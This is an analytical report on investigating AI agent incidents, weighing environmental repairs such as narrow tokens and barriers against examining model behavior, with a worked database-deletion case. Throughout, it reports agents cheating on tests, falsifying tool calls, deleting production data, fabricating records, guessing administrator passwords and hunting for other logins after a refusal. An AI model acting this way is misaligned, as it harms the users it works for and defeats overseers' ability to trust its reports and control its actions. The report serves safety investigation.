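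A model's test score also can't establish whether it cheated in a particular incident. NIST, the US standards institute, advises readers to treat its figures on cheating as what its detection tool found, not as an absolute claim about any model. The same caution applies when an engineer uses such figures in a post-mortem. If the agent that damaged a company's data was running on a model that cheats in 60% of tests, that is a good reason to check whether the model cut a corner, but it isn't proof that it did. A low rate doesn't rule out cheating either, since a model with a rate of 1% still cheats about once in every 100 runs.

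### What METR's 44 incidents show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, but does not measure how often such cases occur. METR gathered them for an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

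| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that asked not to be named | 2 |

Anthropic published 21 incidents in enough detail for METR to use, but that count doesn't show that its models are the worst. The catalogue can't give incident rates either, because nobody knows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed for each incident. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests and picked the most interesting examples. It can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, did part of the scoring.

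The catalogue shows that such conduct isn't confined to one model or one badly configured server. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which removes the most obvious reason to blame the setup. It found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

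Nobody reran these incidents with one condition changed, so we can't tell how much the environment contributed to each. But agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. The difficulty is part of the environment, but, as with the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, the model could have admitted that it had failed.

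## What repairing the environment can and cannot prevent

An investigator who has shown that a model's behavior helped cause an incident can still choose to repair only the environment. The shop might learn from its reruns that the agent often guesses, then limit the token's permissions without trying to fix the guessing. Many engineers would call that the right decision, and they have a strong case.

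### The argument that the model is rarely the fault

In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, Arthur reviews nine public failures from December 2023 to April 2026 and compares each headline with what Arthur thinks broke. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Arthur attributes the deletion to the agent's write access to production and writes, "That is the entire incident." Arthur likewise blames the PocketOS loss on its permissions and backups, and on the way Cursor had condensed the agent's safety rules. Arthur argues that engineers have known how to fix such problems for at least a decade, and that none of the fixes needed a better model.

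The choice of cases favors this argument. Two of the nine, an expired security certificate and a software upgrade that produced badly formed requests, could not have been a model's fault. Only the Replit and PocketOS cases involve an agent that destroyed something. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events and calls agent failures "system failures", in which a model's behavior combines with its credentials, tools and authority. It also warns that a catalogue can't show how well a control works, because it includes no comparison with similar systems that had the control.

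*Replication of Agentic Security Events* paired nearly all of its 108 replications with a control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. In the Replit replication, the agent's software tests ran on the live database, while in the control they ran on a temporary one. Across all the replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained only 2%. Of the 72 real incidents that had caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker; the agent did its task and missed an ordinary hazard.

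The 1% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed each control so that even a reckless agent couldn't cause the reported harm. They also counted only that harm, so an agent that did other damage would have passed. The study is good evidence that removing a hazard prevents the same accident, but weak evidence about what else the agent might do. Older or weaker models also repeated 23 of the incidents that none of the five current models repeated. This is a problem for Arthur because it suggests that better models have prevented some incidents.

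### Barriers that work whatever the motive

With a barrier in place, investigators also don't have to work out why the agent acted as it did. An access token without permission to delete databases stops a confused agent and a determined one equally well. Vaughan draws this lesson from the Codex file deletions and calls the right defence "architectural, not behavioural".

Lebedel makes the same case in *AI Agent Failures Are a Permissions Problem*, written for StackOne, a company that sells permission controls. Lebedel cites a public database of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, in which an AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness, meaning that the agent did more than its user had asked. Lebedel argues for permission controls even though overeagerness sounds like a fact about models, because a prompt is only a request, whereas an agent "stops where its permissions stop". Lebedel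 concedes that permissions don't make an agent any less eager.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with an enforced limit. Coding agents worked on small projects with and without a one-page file of rules, and a gate, which was a filter with no AI model in it, screened requests to a simulated web service. In five of the 90 runs behind the gate, agents made a total of 11 forbidden requests, and the gate blocked and logged them all. Three of those five runs had no rules file and two had one, which is far too few to tell whether the file helped. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file never used the web service without the gate, so the experiment can't show what the rules would have done alone. The file's one clear effect was on OpenAI's Codex, whose score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68% when it followed a rule that conflicted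 with its tasks.

### How medicine ranks repairs

Hospitals have a ranking of corrective actions that supports the engineers. IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide to investigating medical accidents, reproduces the Action Hierarchy that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. The department modelled it on a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. Stronger actions rely less on people remembering to do the right thing. The last column below is an attempt to extend the ranking to agents.

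| Strength | Examples in a hospital | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that physically fits only the correct connector; a simpler process | A token that can't delete databases |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts about drug interactions; checklists | A harness that checks the target of each deletion |
| Weaker | Double checks, warning labels, new policies, training | A person who approves each command; a rule in the prompt |

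IHI asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action in every review, and the Joint Commission's *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* ask for one for each root cause. Both say weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

Human approval ranks surprisingly low here, with some reason. Lebedel describes an agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill after a person had approved its request. In the replications, asking a simulated user for confirmation prevented all harm in 135 runs, but the simulated user approved only what the task specified and was not subject to fatigue. Even so, one model finished only 7 of 27 tasks when confirmation was required.

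Rules did poorly in the replications, as expected from the ranking. The researchers chose incidents that the models usually repeated, and agents still caused harm in 67 to 80% of runs when the user's message included the relevant rule again. A warning after each tool's output that named both the hazard and its consequence worked better. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one run in 40, though other models still caused harm in up to 62%.

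Training a nurse is in the bottom row, but retraining a model may belong higher, because a model doesn't forget its training on a busy night the way a nurse might. Challinor and Berzins use a three-tier version of the ranking that puts removing or replacing the hazard at the top, above physical barriers. A company that replaces a model that evades blocks with one that doesn't has arguably removed a hazard. But retraining is hard to check and seldom removes a disposition completely. Medicine's ranking therefore supports strong barriers over prompts and reminders, but it doesn't settle whether adding barriers is better than improving the model.

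### One closed route among several

The main objection to stopping an investigation at environmental causes is that an agent may find another way through after they are fixed. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents got past a rebuilt server through a previously unknown flaw.

Even a careful engineer can miss a route that an agent could exploit. Dhuri built four boundaries to test and accidentally created a fifth, because the test software put four companies' API keys (passwords for using their models) where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display. Agents found three unrelated ways to fake it: installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process,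 and replacing the program that reports the screen's resolution. Checking that this program is genuine would leave the other two methods open.

A simple model shows how much the number of routes matters. Suppose the shop's network again blocks a download the agent needs. Let *d* be the probability that the agent looks for a way around the block, *n* the number of possible routes, and *p* the probability that any one of them works. If the routes are independent and the agent tries them until one works or none are left, then:

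incident probability = *d* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one route works. With *d* = 0.2, *p* = 0.3 and five routes, that probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the incident probability is 0.166. These numbers are invented, so only the comparison between repairs matters.

| Repair | Five routes | One route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.060 |
| Close one route | 0.152 | 0 |
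| Halve every route's chance of working | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| Halve the agent's tendency to look | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| Add a barrier to every route that stops 99% of otherwise successful attempts | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

If there is only one route, closing it solves the problem. If there are five, closing one lowers the risk by only about 9%, because the agent usually succeeds by another. Halving the agent's tendency to look for a route lowers the risk much more, and a good barrier on every route lowers it far more still. The model therefore supports the engineers' case for strong barriers much more than it supports a post-mortem that closes only the route the agent used.

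### When the routes are not independent

Real routes often share a weakness. If all five depend on one stolen login, they work or fail together, and the risk is only 0.06. Closing one route doesn't change that risk, but cancelling the login closes all five. At the other extreme, if the routes fail at different times so that one is always open, the risk reaches 0.2, and closing one may again make no difference.

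Barriers can share a weakness too. Suppose all five routes pass through one checkpoint that stops 99% of the agents that would otherwise have got through. The risk falls to 0.0017, which is lower than with five separate barriers. But if there is a 5% chance that an unknown flaw in the checkpoint lets everything through, the risk rises to about 0.010, or six times as much.

The model also assumes that a repair does not change *d*. Blocking a route can make an honest task harder or impossible, which may push the agent to look for other routes. In the example with five routes, an increase in *d* from 0.2 to only 0.22 would cancel the benefit of closing one. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) likewise splits the risk into an agent's attempts and the environment's tendency to let them succeed, and warns that the two influence each other.

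Bouke's model adds repeated attempts. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting out at each attempt and never finishes or gives up, it has a 63% chance of getting out within 100 attempts. If it also has a 4% chance of giving up each time, its total chance of getting out cannot exceed 20%, however long it runs.

An agent needs a way to give up, and the environment can provide one. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight model configurations on obstacles such as a folder they had no permission to change. When an agent needed outside help, it almost always gathered enough evidence to know this, yet a third of these runs continued until they used up their 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence. When the researchers added a tool for handing the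 problem to a person and told the agents that not finishing was acceptable, the share of runs with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and hardly improved. Changing the environment can therefore reduce *d* as well as *p*, but by how much depends on the model.

### Do agents really look for another route?

Repairing the environment can prevent much of an agent's cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts available and tried four repairs, including hiding files the agents didn't need and protecting the program that graded them. Each repair alone reduced cheating by 20 to 42%. All four together reduced it by 88%, from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without significantly reducing how often the models succeeded honestly.

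The single repairs did far better than the 9% in the route model, perhaps because each closed several shortcuts at once. Another possible reason is that every task had an honest solution, so an agent that lost its shortcut could still do the work. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, all 13 models cheated more. Thaman expects such repairs to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

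Evidence from blocked actions is mixed. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that hit a network block were refused 10.5 times on average, but retrying the same download isn't the same as looking for another route. Vaughan reports that when OpenAI's automatic reviewer refuses an action, the agent finds a safer alternative in over half of cases. The replications also suggest that most harm is accidental. The researchers found a cause for 118 of 208 harmful runs, and in 94 of those the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never noticed the hazard. In another 42 runs, however, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when a warning came right before it.

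### When it is sound to stop at the environment

An investigation is most justified in stopping at environmental causes when the agent erred by accident, the harm can happen in only a few ways and the investigator knows them, and someone has tested the barrier against that same agent.

An agent that mistakes a home directory for a temporary folder may try to delete the user's photographs by accident. It has no reason to look for another way to delete photographs, but if it still believes the folder is temporary after the sandbox refuses the deletion, it may try again with higher permissions. The agent's operator should therefore check what the agent does after a refusal before treating the error as a simple slip.

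Routes to a harm are easiest to count when they all require the same permission. The shop's agent can delete the customer database in dozens of ways, but each needs a token with permission to delete it. Removing that permission blocks them all, unless the agent finds another token, as PocketOS's agent did. A list of forbidden commands offers less protection because, as Vaughan notes, it catches only the patterns its author thought of. In the replications, agents caused harm in 26 of 730 runs when their tools had checks. When the researchers changed the hazard to get past the check, for example by moving protected data to an address that wasn't on the forbidden list, agents caused harm in 98 of 352 runs.

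Testing a barrier means letting the agent, or a stronger one, try to get through. If about 300 independent attempts all fail, that is good evidence that fewer than one in 100 would succeed. Zhong and colleagues automated this process. One AI agent attacked a test's scoring program, a second patched it, and a third confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed. On a benchmark where every task used the same scoring program, this reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero. On a more varied benchmark, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

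*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, describes a developer that worked on both the model and its training tasks. The developer added examples of corrected cheating to the model's training, and had a "hack agent" probe the tasks until it could no longer find a way to cheat. The agent found many ways to cheat that the developer's earlier clean-up had missed.

### When it is not

If the agent was searching for a way past a restriction, closing the route it found may not be enough, because it may try others. Such a search is often visible in the logs. For example, an agent that meets a refusal, tries a different method, and then looks for somebody else's login is trying one option after another, and the investigator can't see what else it would try. Patching can also make the next attempt harder to recognise. In the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards,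 and Society* (2026), models in training kept exploiting loopholes after each patch unless the patch repaired the reward itself, and some later exploits looked more compliant with the new rules.

Investigators also need to consider more than the barrier if the same behavior has appeared elsewhere. The shop's narrow token does not stop an agent from guessing which customer to refund. A barrier can also hide how often a model attempts a prohibited action. Bouke cites an evaluation in which agents attempted such an action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three.

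The number of places that use a model matters most to its developer. Suppose 1,000 companies each give the model one task like the shop's, with five routes around the block. Without repairs, about 166 of them have an incident. If half the companies install the 99% barrier on every route, the total falls to about 85. If the developer instead halves the model's tendency to look for a way around, the total falls to about 83 without any work by customers. OpenAI reported roughly a halving between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its measure of serious misaligned behavior. With both repairs, about 42 companies still have an incident, nearly all in the half without the barrier.

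## How to write an investigation that includes the model

A developer can train a bad behavior out of a model only if it knows the behavior exists. Its customers see the behavior, but the developer will learn little from their post-mortems if each one names only an access token or a network rule as the cause. The seven steps below let customers include the model's behavior in the report without all having to explain it.

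1. Save the records before repairing anything.
2. List the causes, and date the list, before anyone discusses repairs.
3. Report environmental and model-level findings under separate headings.
4. Ask whether the agent would have looked for another route if someone had closed the one it took.
5. State where the search for causes ended, and why.
6. Keep a register of findings that have no repair yet, each with an owner and a review date.
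7. Reopen the investigation if the same behavior appears elsewhere.

Steps 1 and 5 come from published advice, including The Human Diver's suggestion to state in the report where the investigation stopped. Steps 2 and 7 extend published methods. The other three are proposals, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### From the list of causes to the register

An engineer who fills in causes and repairs together may reword a cause until it fits a repair. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, an accident investigation guide from an oil and gas industry group, has investigators finish a map of the causes before they form recommendations. Investigators can also date the list of causes, a step that isn't in the guide. A reviewer can then compare versions, though anyone can still change a cause later. Researchers could use the dated lists to find out how often model-level causes disappear between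 the draft and the final report.

The entry under the model-level heading can be a single line, such as "The agent deleted a live database without checking it, and nobody investigated why." Some findings need an entry under both headings. If a model responds to the shop's instruction not to bother the staff by guessing about deletions, the instruction belongs under the environmental heading and the guessing under the model-level one.

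Investigators may be able to tell from the logs whether the agent would have tried another route. If it was blocked at any point, an engineer can read what it did next. Otherwise, the team can rerun the task with the route it used closed. It is acceptable to report that nobody knows, but then the repair should cover every route.

HPOG asks that every recommendation be practical and name the party responsible for it. This works for recommendations but leaves no place for a cause that nobody can repair yet. "The model tends to guess" fails the tests of a ticketable repair, so it belongs in the register. Its owner there has to follow up on the finding but isn't responsible for fixing the model. The shop's engineer can't retrain the model, but can rerun the cleanup task whenever the developer releases a new version. On the review date, the owner proposes a repair, sets another date, or explains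 why the finding no longer matters.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* advises engineers to record the assumptions behind a design and review the design when events contradict them. One of its examples is TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. TCAS has to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly no faster than 600. With that assumption recorded, an engineer can find the requirement that depends on it if aircraft get faster. The same principle applies to the shop's repair, which assumes that the agent holds only a narrow token. Anyone who later widens the token for another job should know that doing so reopens the case.

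Recognising the same behavior in another incident is harder. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an open problem. For reopening a case, how the incident is described matters more than how recurrences are counted. The description "customer database lost" matches few other incidents, while "the agent took an irreversible step because of a name" also matches a lost mail archive, and perhaps the home directories that agents mistook for temporary folders.

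### AcciMap: following each cause upwards

Rasmussen, who described why investigators stop early, also developed the AcciMap, which makes stopping early harder. It is a diagram of an accident's causes, with the immediate events at the bottom, the organisations involved above them, and regulators, government and society at the top.

In HPOG's version, the investigator reviews the evidence and fills the bottom rows with the immediate physical causes and people's actions. Then, for each one, the investigator looks for contributing factors at the higher levels and draws lines to connect them. Finally, the investigator applies the same test as NASA to every line, asking whether the effect, and the accident itself, would probably have happened without the cause.

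HPOG also sets the organisational level as the minimum depth for each chain. Readers can check whether an investigator has followed this rule, which they can't do with most stop rules.

The method needs one adjustment for an agent. HPOG places anything beyond the control of the organisations involved at the external level, along with regulation and market forces. If the shop counts only itself as involved, the model's training ends up there too, as a fact of life that nobody can change. The shop should therefore give the developer its own level. For two of the immediate causes, it might then look for the following:

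| Level | Above the broad token | Above the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Do customers choose agents that are quick to set up? | Do customers prefer agents that finish without asking? |
| Developer | Does the setup guide recommend full access? | Did training reward finishing over asking, and who approved the release? |
| Shop | It had no rule about tokens for agents | Its harness told the agent not to bother the staff |
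| Immediate events | The token allowed the deletion | The agent guessed from the database's name |

The shop can ask the questions in the upper rows but can't answer them. The developer may be able to. Both columns lead to the developer, so even investigators who consider only environmental causes have a reason to contact it.

HPOG advises wording each cause so that a reader can see what should have been different, for example "inadequate training" instead of "training". An investigator following this advice would write "the agent did not check whether anyone was using the database" rather than "AI error".

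### CAST: examining everyone who had control

Investigators using Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), ask who or what was supposed to keep the system safe and why they did not. In CAST, a controller is any person, organisation or machine that directs something else, so a model and the people who trained it can both be controllers.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, applied the method to a health care model. It was not an agent, but it made decisions that affected people. A health system used it to score patients and automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile in a program for people with complex needs. Black patients in the program turned out to be significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model was underestimating how much care Black patients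 needed. The analysis had five steps:

1. **Assemble the facts.** The loss was injury or death. The hazard was that the system failed to enroll high-risk patients.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. It included the engineers, the administrators, the doctors, the model and the patients.
3. **Examine each controller.** The analysts asked what each was responsible for, what it did and why. The model was predicting insurance claims instead of medical need. The engineers had chosen claims because they had no better measure and knew little about the medical context. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they couldn't see. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias themselves.
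4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure.** The model had a great deal of authority, and nobody received information about how its decisions turned out.
5. **Plan improvements.** The recommendations included bringing medical experts into the design, publishing results without patients' names, and having the model advise doctors instead of enrolling patients itself. Another was to train the model to predict something else, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

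The analysts recommended a repair to the model itself, training it differently, because their method required them to examine the model and its engineers. This repair was easier than the ones most agents would need, since the model produced a single score and the engineers could name what it should predict instead.

Walsh and Schulker had earlier reviewed 100 AI incidents and found that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe actions and the solutions might be. Investigators may therefore never need a category for the model on a form that records only hazards and losses.

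CAST can also take an investigation past the people closest to an accident to decisions made far above them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the example of Comair Flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, but nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew believed they were on the right runway, but construction had changed the taxi route and their chart was out of date. The airport had faxed a notice about local conditions to the airline, which did not include it in the crew's papers. One air traffic controller was doing two jobs that officials further up had said, only verbally, should be done by two people. Those officials had also limited overtime without considering the effect on safety.

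For the shop's deletion, a CAST analysis might begin like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Free up space without losing live data | Deleted the live database | It apparently took the name to mean the data was old |
| The engineer | Set a clear task and suitable access | Asked the agent to clear out "the old stuff" with a broad token | Expected it to ask if it was unsure |
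| The shop's managers | Make sure the data could survive a mistake | Left the backups beside the database | They were busy and had never lost data |
| The developer's training team | Produce a model that checks before irreversible steps | Unknown to the shop | Unknown to the shop |
| The developer's release managers | Decide whether the model is fit to sell | Released it | Unknown to the shop |

The unknowns are useful because they show exactly where the shop stopped looking. They also correspond to decisions that have mattered in practice, such as Anthropic's choice to release the version of Mythos 5 that lacked the practice tasks on when to stop.

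CAST's main advantage over an AcciMap is that it makes the investigator look for missing information as well as events. The shop has no regular way to tell the developer about bad guesses, and the developer has no way to warn the shop about bad guesses elsewhere. No single event in the shop's timeline would have shown this. A small company can probably manage with a one-page AcciMap, but a developer whose model has thousands of customers has good reason to draw the whole structure.

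In CAST, investigators look for mistaken beliefs behind each unsafe action. Following the MIT notes, they assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. This part of CAST fits agents badly, because an assumption that is fair for pilots needs to be tested for a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they had no permission to do it, so correcting their beliefs would not have been enough. An investigator who finds no mistaken belief should ask what the training rewarded.

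### Which records to keep

All of this depends on evidence that companies often don't have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request:

| Kind of record | What it would include for the shop's agent | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The request, the agent's reasoning and every command | What the agent did and what it had seen by then |
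| System documentation and access | The system prompt, the harness code, the model version and, from the developer, information about training | What predisposed the agent to act this way |
| Information about tools | The token's permissions and any faults in the tools | What the agent could do, and whether a tool misled it |

Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change in permissions and which risks the company had accepted. Without these, an investigator can establish that the token was too broad but not how that happened. Detailed logs contain private data, so a company has to decide in advance who may read them and how long to keep them.

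AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a guide for practitioners, warns that stopping an agent can destroy evidence. It recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only if those measures are not enough. Revoking credentials usually stops the damage while leaving the agent's working memory intact.

The guide also advises investigators to find out whether the agent could write to its own record. In the Replit case, the agent falsely claimed that nobody could restore the deleted database, and it fabricated records. Investigators should also check whether the harness condensed the conversation before the incident. Condensing saves space but can remove an important instruction.

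### Altered transcripts in the OpenAI case

The agents that attacked Hugging Face paid close attention to their own records because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found that more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained falsified tool calls, meaning the transcript did not match what the agent had run. However, OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

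These accounts are compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed the stored logs. METR's 7% are a different kind of tampering, in which an agent caused a false result and the log recorded it accurately. METR also looked for transcripts that agents had edited afterwards and detected none, though it couldn't rule them out.

If OpenAI meant that its monitors always saw what the agents had really done, METR's finding is evidence against that claim, unless the monitors used a different log. OpenAI doesn't explain which it meant, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. The falsified calls probably misled nobody, because all the ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing for them. But METR notes that more subtle falsification would have been harder to find.

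So a company needs two protections. The first is to store logs where the agent can't write, and to copy them early. METR's copy of the message board dates from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to servers that ran Artifactory. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but the timing left some doubt.

The second protection is an independent record of what happened, because a write-protected log can still contain a false result. The shop could compare the agent's transcript with its hosting company's record of deletions. If the transcript shows a harmless command when the database disappeared, the mismatch is important evidence about the agent.

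### OpenAI's escalation protocol

Good records would not have been enough at OpenAI, because its leaders missed the importance of the message board that responders had found on June 27. In its August report, OpenAI set out a plan to add a misalignment protocol to its existing response plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol has four parts:

- It will define which behaviors require escalation and how severe each one is. The examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
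- It will ensure that a warning reaches the right people, whether it comes from an automated monitor or an employee.
- It will name the teams that must take part, including security and safety staff.
- It will settle who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI also expects teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive. It is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

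The pause rule is an improvement because a run now halts when there is uncertainty. Under it, the on-call staff on June 27 would have needed a good explanation of the alert to let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The rule still depends on what counts as a false positive. A responder who expects hacking in a hacking test could dismiss an alert about hacking within five minutes. It therefore helps to list unauthorised coordination as a separate trigger, since nothing in ExploitGym required a message board.

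The plan is less specific about restarts. OpenAI will decide who approves them, but its description doesn't specify what that person must first know about the model. In July, OpenAI resumed the tests after repairing only the environment. Requiring a written answer to step 4 before any restart would address this.

### What the procedure costs

A thorough investigation can be expensive. METR's took three researchers six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in AI model credits, and it covered less than a week of activity in any depth. The shop's fifty reruns would cost far less, but someone would still have to build the spare server and read the results.

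The blog Entropic Thoughts, in a summary of Leveson's handbook on CAST, argues that investigators can learn more by analysing fewer accidents in greater depth. A company could use separate headings and a stated stopping point for every incident, since these take only minutes. It could reserve reruns for cases where the agent continued after a refusal, the behavior has appeared before, or a routine request led to a serious loss.

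False alarms also take time. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 harmless runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each of the 100 alerts takes half an hour to dismiss, the company needs 50 hours of staff time a day. Tired reviewers will start to dismiss alerts without reading them, and a rule that pauses work after every unresolved alert will make them unpopular. OpenAI's plan to page staff only for the most severe alerts is a reasonable compromise. But automated monitors can't replace people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

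The procedure could also encourage speculation about motives. An engineer required to fill in "model-level findings" may write that the agent panicked or wanted to please. AI Investigations recommends separating observation from inference, and illustrates why with a case from February 2026, in which an agent deleted much of the inbox of an alignment director at Meta despite an instruction not to act. The most-cited explanation is the operator's own reconstruction, that the harness lost the instruction when it condensed the conversation. This may be right, but nobody else has examined it.

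A model-level finding doesn't need to include a motive. "The agent attempted the deletion in 20 of 50 reruns" describes a tendency that the developer can check. If the investigator suggests a motive without testing it against other explanations, the report should label it as a guess.

Using AI to read the logs saves time but can introduce bias. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies from the model but was not confident that investigators would have caught them.

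### The database incident, written up twice

In its usual form, the shop's report might read as follows:

> On March 3, an engineer asked the AI agent to free up disk space. The agent misinterpreted the request and deleted the customer database and its backups. The root cause was an access token with excessive permissions. The lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups also contributed. Maria has restricted the token and moved the backups to a separate server. Tom is due to add a confirmation step for deletions by March 6.

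Every sentence in this version is accurate, and the repairs are good. The next version follows the seven steps. Its rerun results are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | On March 3, an engineer asked the agent to clear out "the old stuff". The agent deleted the live customer database and the backups in the same folder. |
| Records | Before making repairs, Maria copied the agent's transcript, the harness settings and the hosting company's deletion log. The transcript and the deletion log agree. |
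| Environmental findings, March 5 | The token allowed any deletion. The harness did not ask for confirmation. The shop had no separate backup. The request did not define "old". The harness told the agent not to bother the staff. Without that line, the agent attempted the deletion in 5 of 50 reruns instead of 20. |
| Model-level findings, March 5 | The agent did not check whether anyone was using the database. It attempted the same deletion in 20 of 50 reruns under the original conditions, while a rival model did so in one of 50. The transcript calls the data out of date. Nobody has tested whether the database's name was the reason. |
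| Other routes | With a narrow token, the agent again attempted the deletion in 20 of 50 reruns, and every attempt failed. In 17 it reported the refusal. In three it searched the server for another login. |
| Repairs, agreed March 6 | Restrict the token, require confirmation, move the backups, write a clearer cleanup request, delete the line about not bothering the staff, and remove stored logins from the server. Each repair has an owner, a due date and a check. |
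| Where the search ended | At the model's training, because the shop has no access to the developer's records. The shop has not ruled training out as a cause. |
| Register | "The agent deletes data without checking whether anyone uses it." Maria will repeat the reruns on each new version of the model. Review on June 1. |
| | "After a refusal, the agent sometimes looks for another login." Tom will send the logs and rerun results to the developer. Review on April 1. |
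| Reopen if | The agent takes another irreversible step without checking, another customer reports similar behavior, or anyone gives the agent wider permissions. |

The second version takes perhaps two more days of work, but it contains three easy repairs that the first lacks. One is a clearer cleanup request. The other two are deleting the line about the staff and removing the stored logins. The shop had no reason to do either until the reruns showed the line's effect and the agent looking for the logins.

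## Who investigates, and with what access

The shop's improved report still ends at the model's training, because only the developer has the training records. Anthropic, as a developer, could rerun its models, question fresh copies of them, try to read their internal state and look for precedents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company had already documented one Claude model rationalising price-fixing and another hunting for users' credentials. But a developer has an interest in what an investigation of its own model finds, and outside investigators, who have less of one, see only what the developer agrees to show them.

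### What METR asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR published a proposal for outside investigations, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are what this report has called dispositions.

METR wants companies to systematically log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

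One group of questions covers the scope and character of the behavior. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards in place. They would also ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

The other group of questions covers the behavior's origins: whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the cause. A developer that plans to retrain the model has to answer the last question, while a company can restrict an access token's permissions without doing so.

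METR also listed the access that investigators would need. The next day, it agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so readers can compare the access it got with that list.

| Access in the proposal | What it would help to establish | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Whether the behavior recurs, and what changes it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that drove most of the attack |
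| Complete transcripts, or the environments | What happened, and what the agents wrote about it | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | How the company set up the agents and the data | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, using an AI model to flag examples | How often similar behavior occurred in training | Not part of the inquiry |
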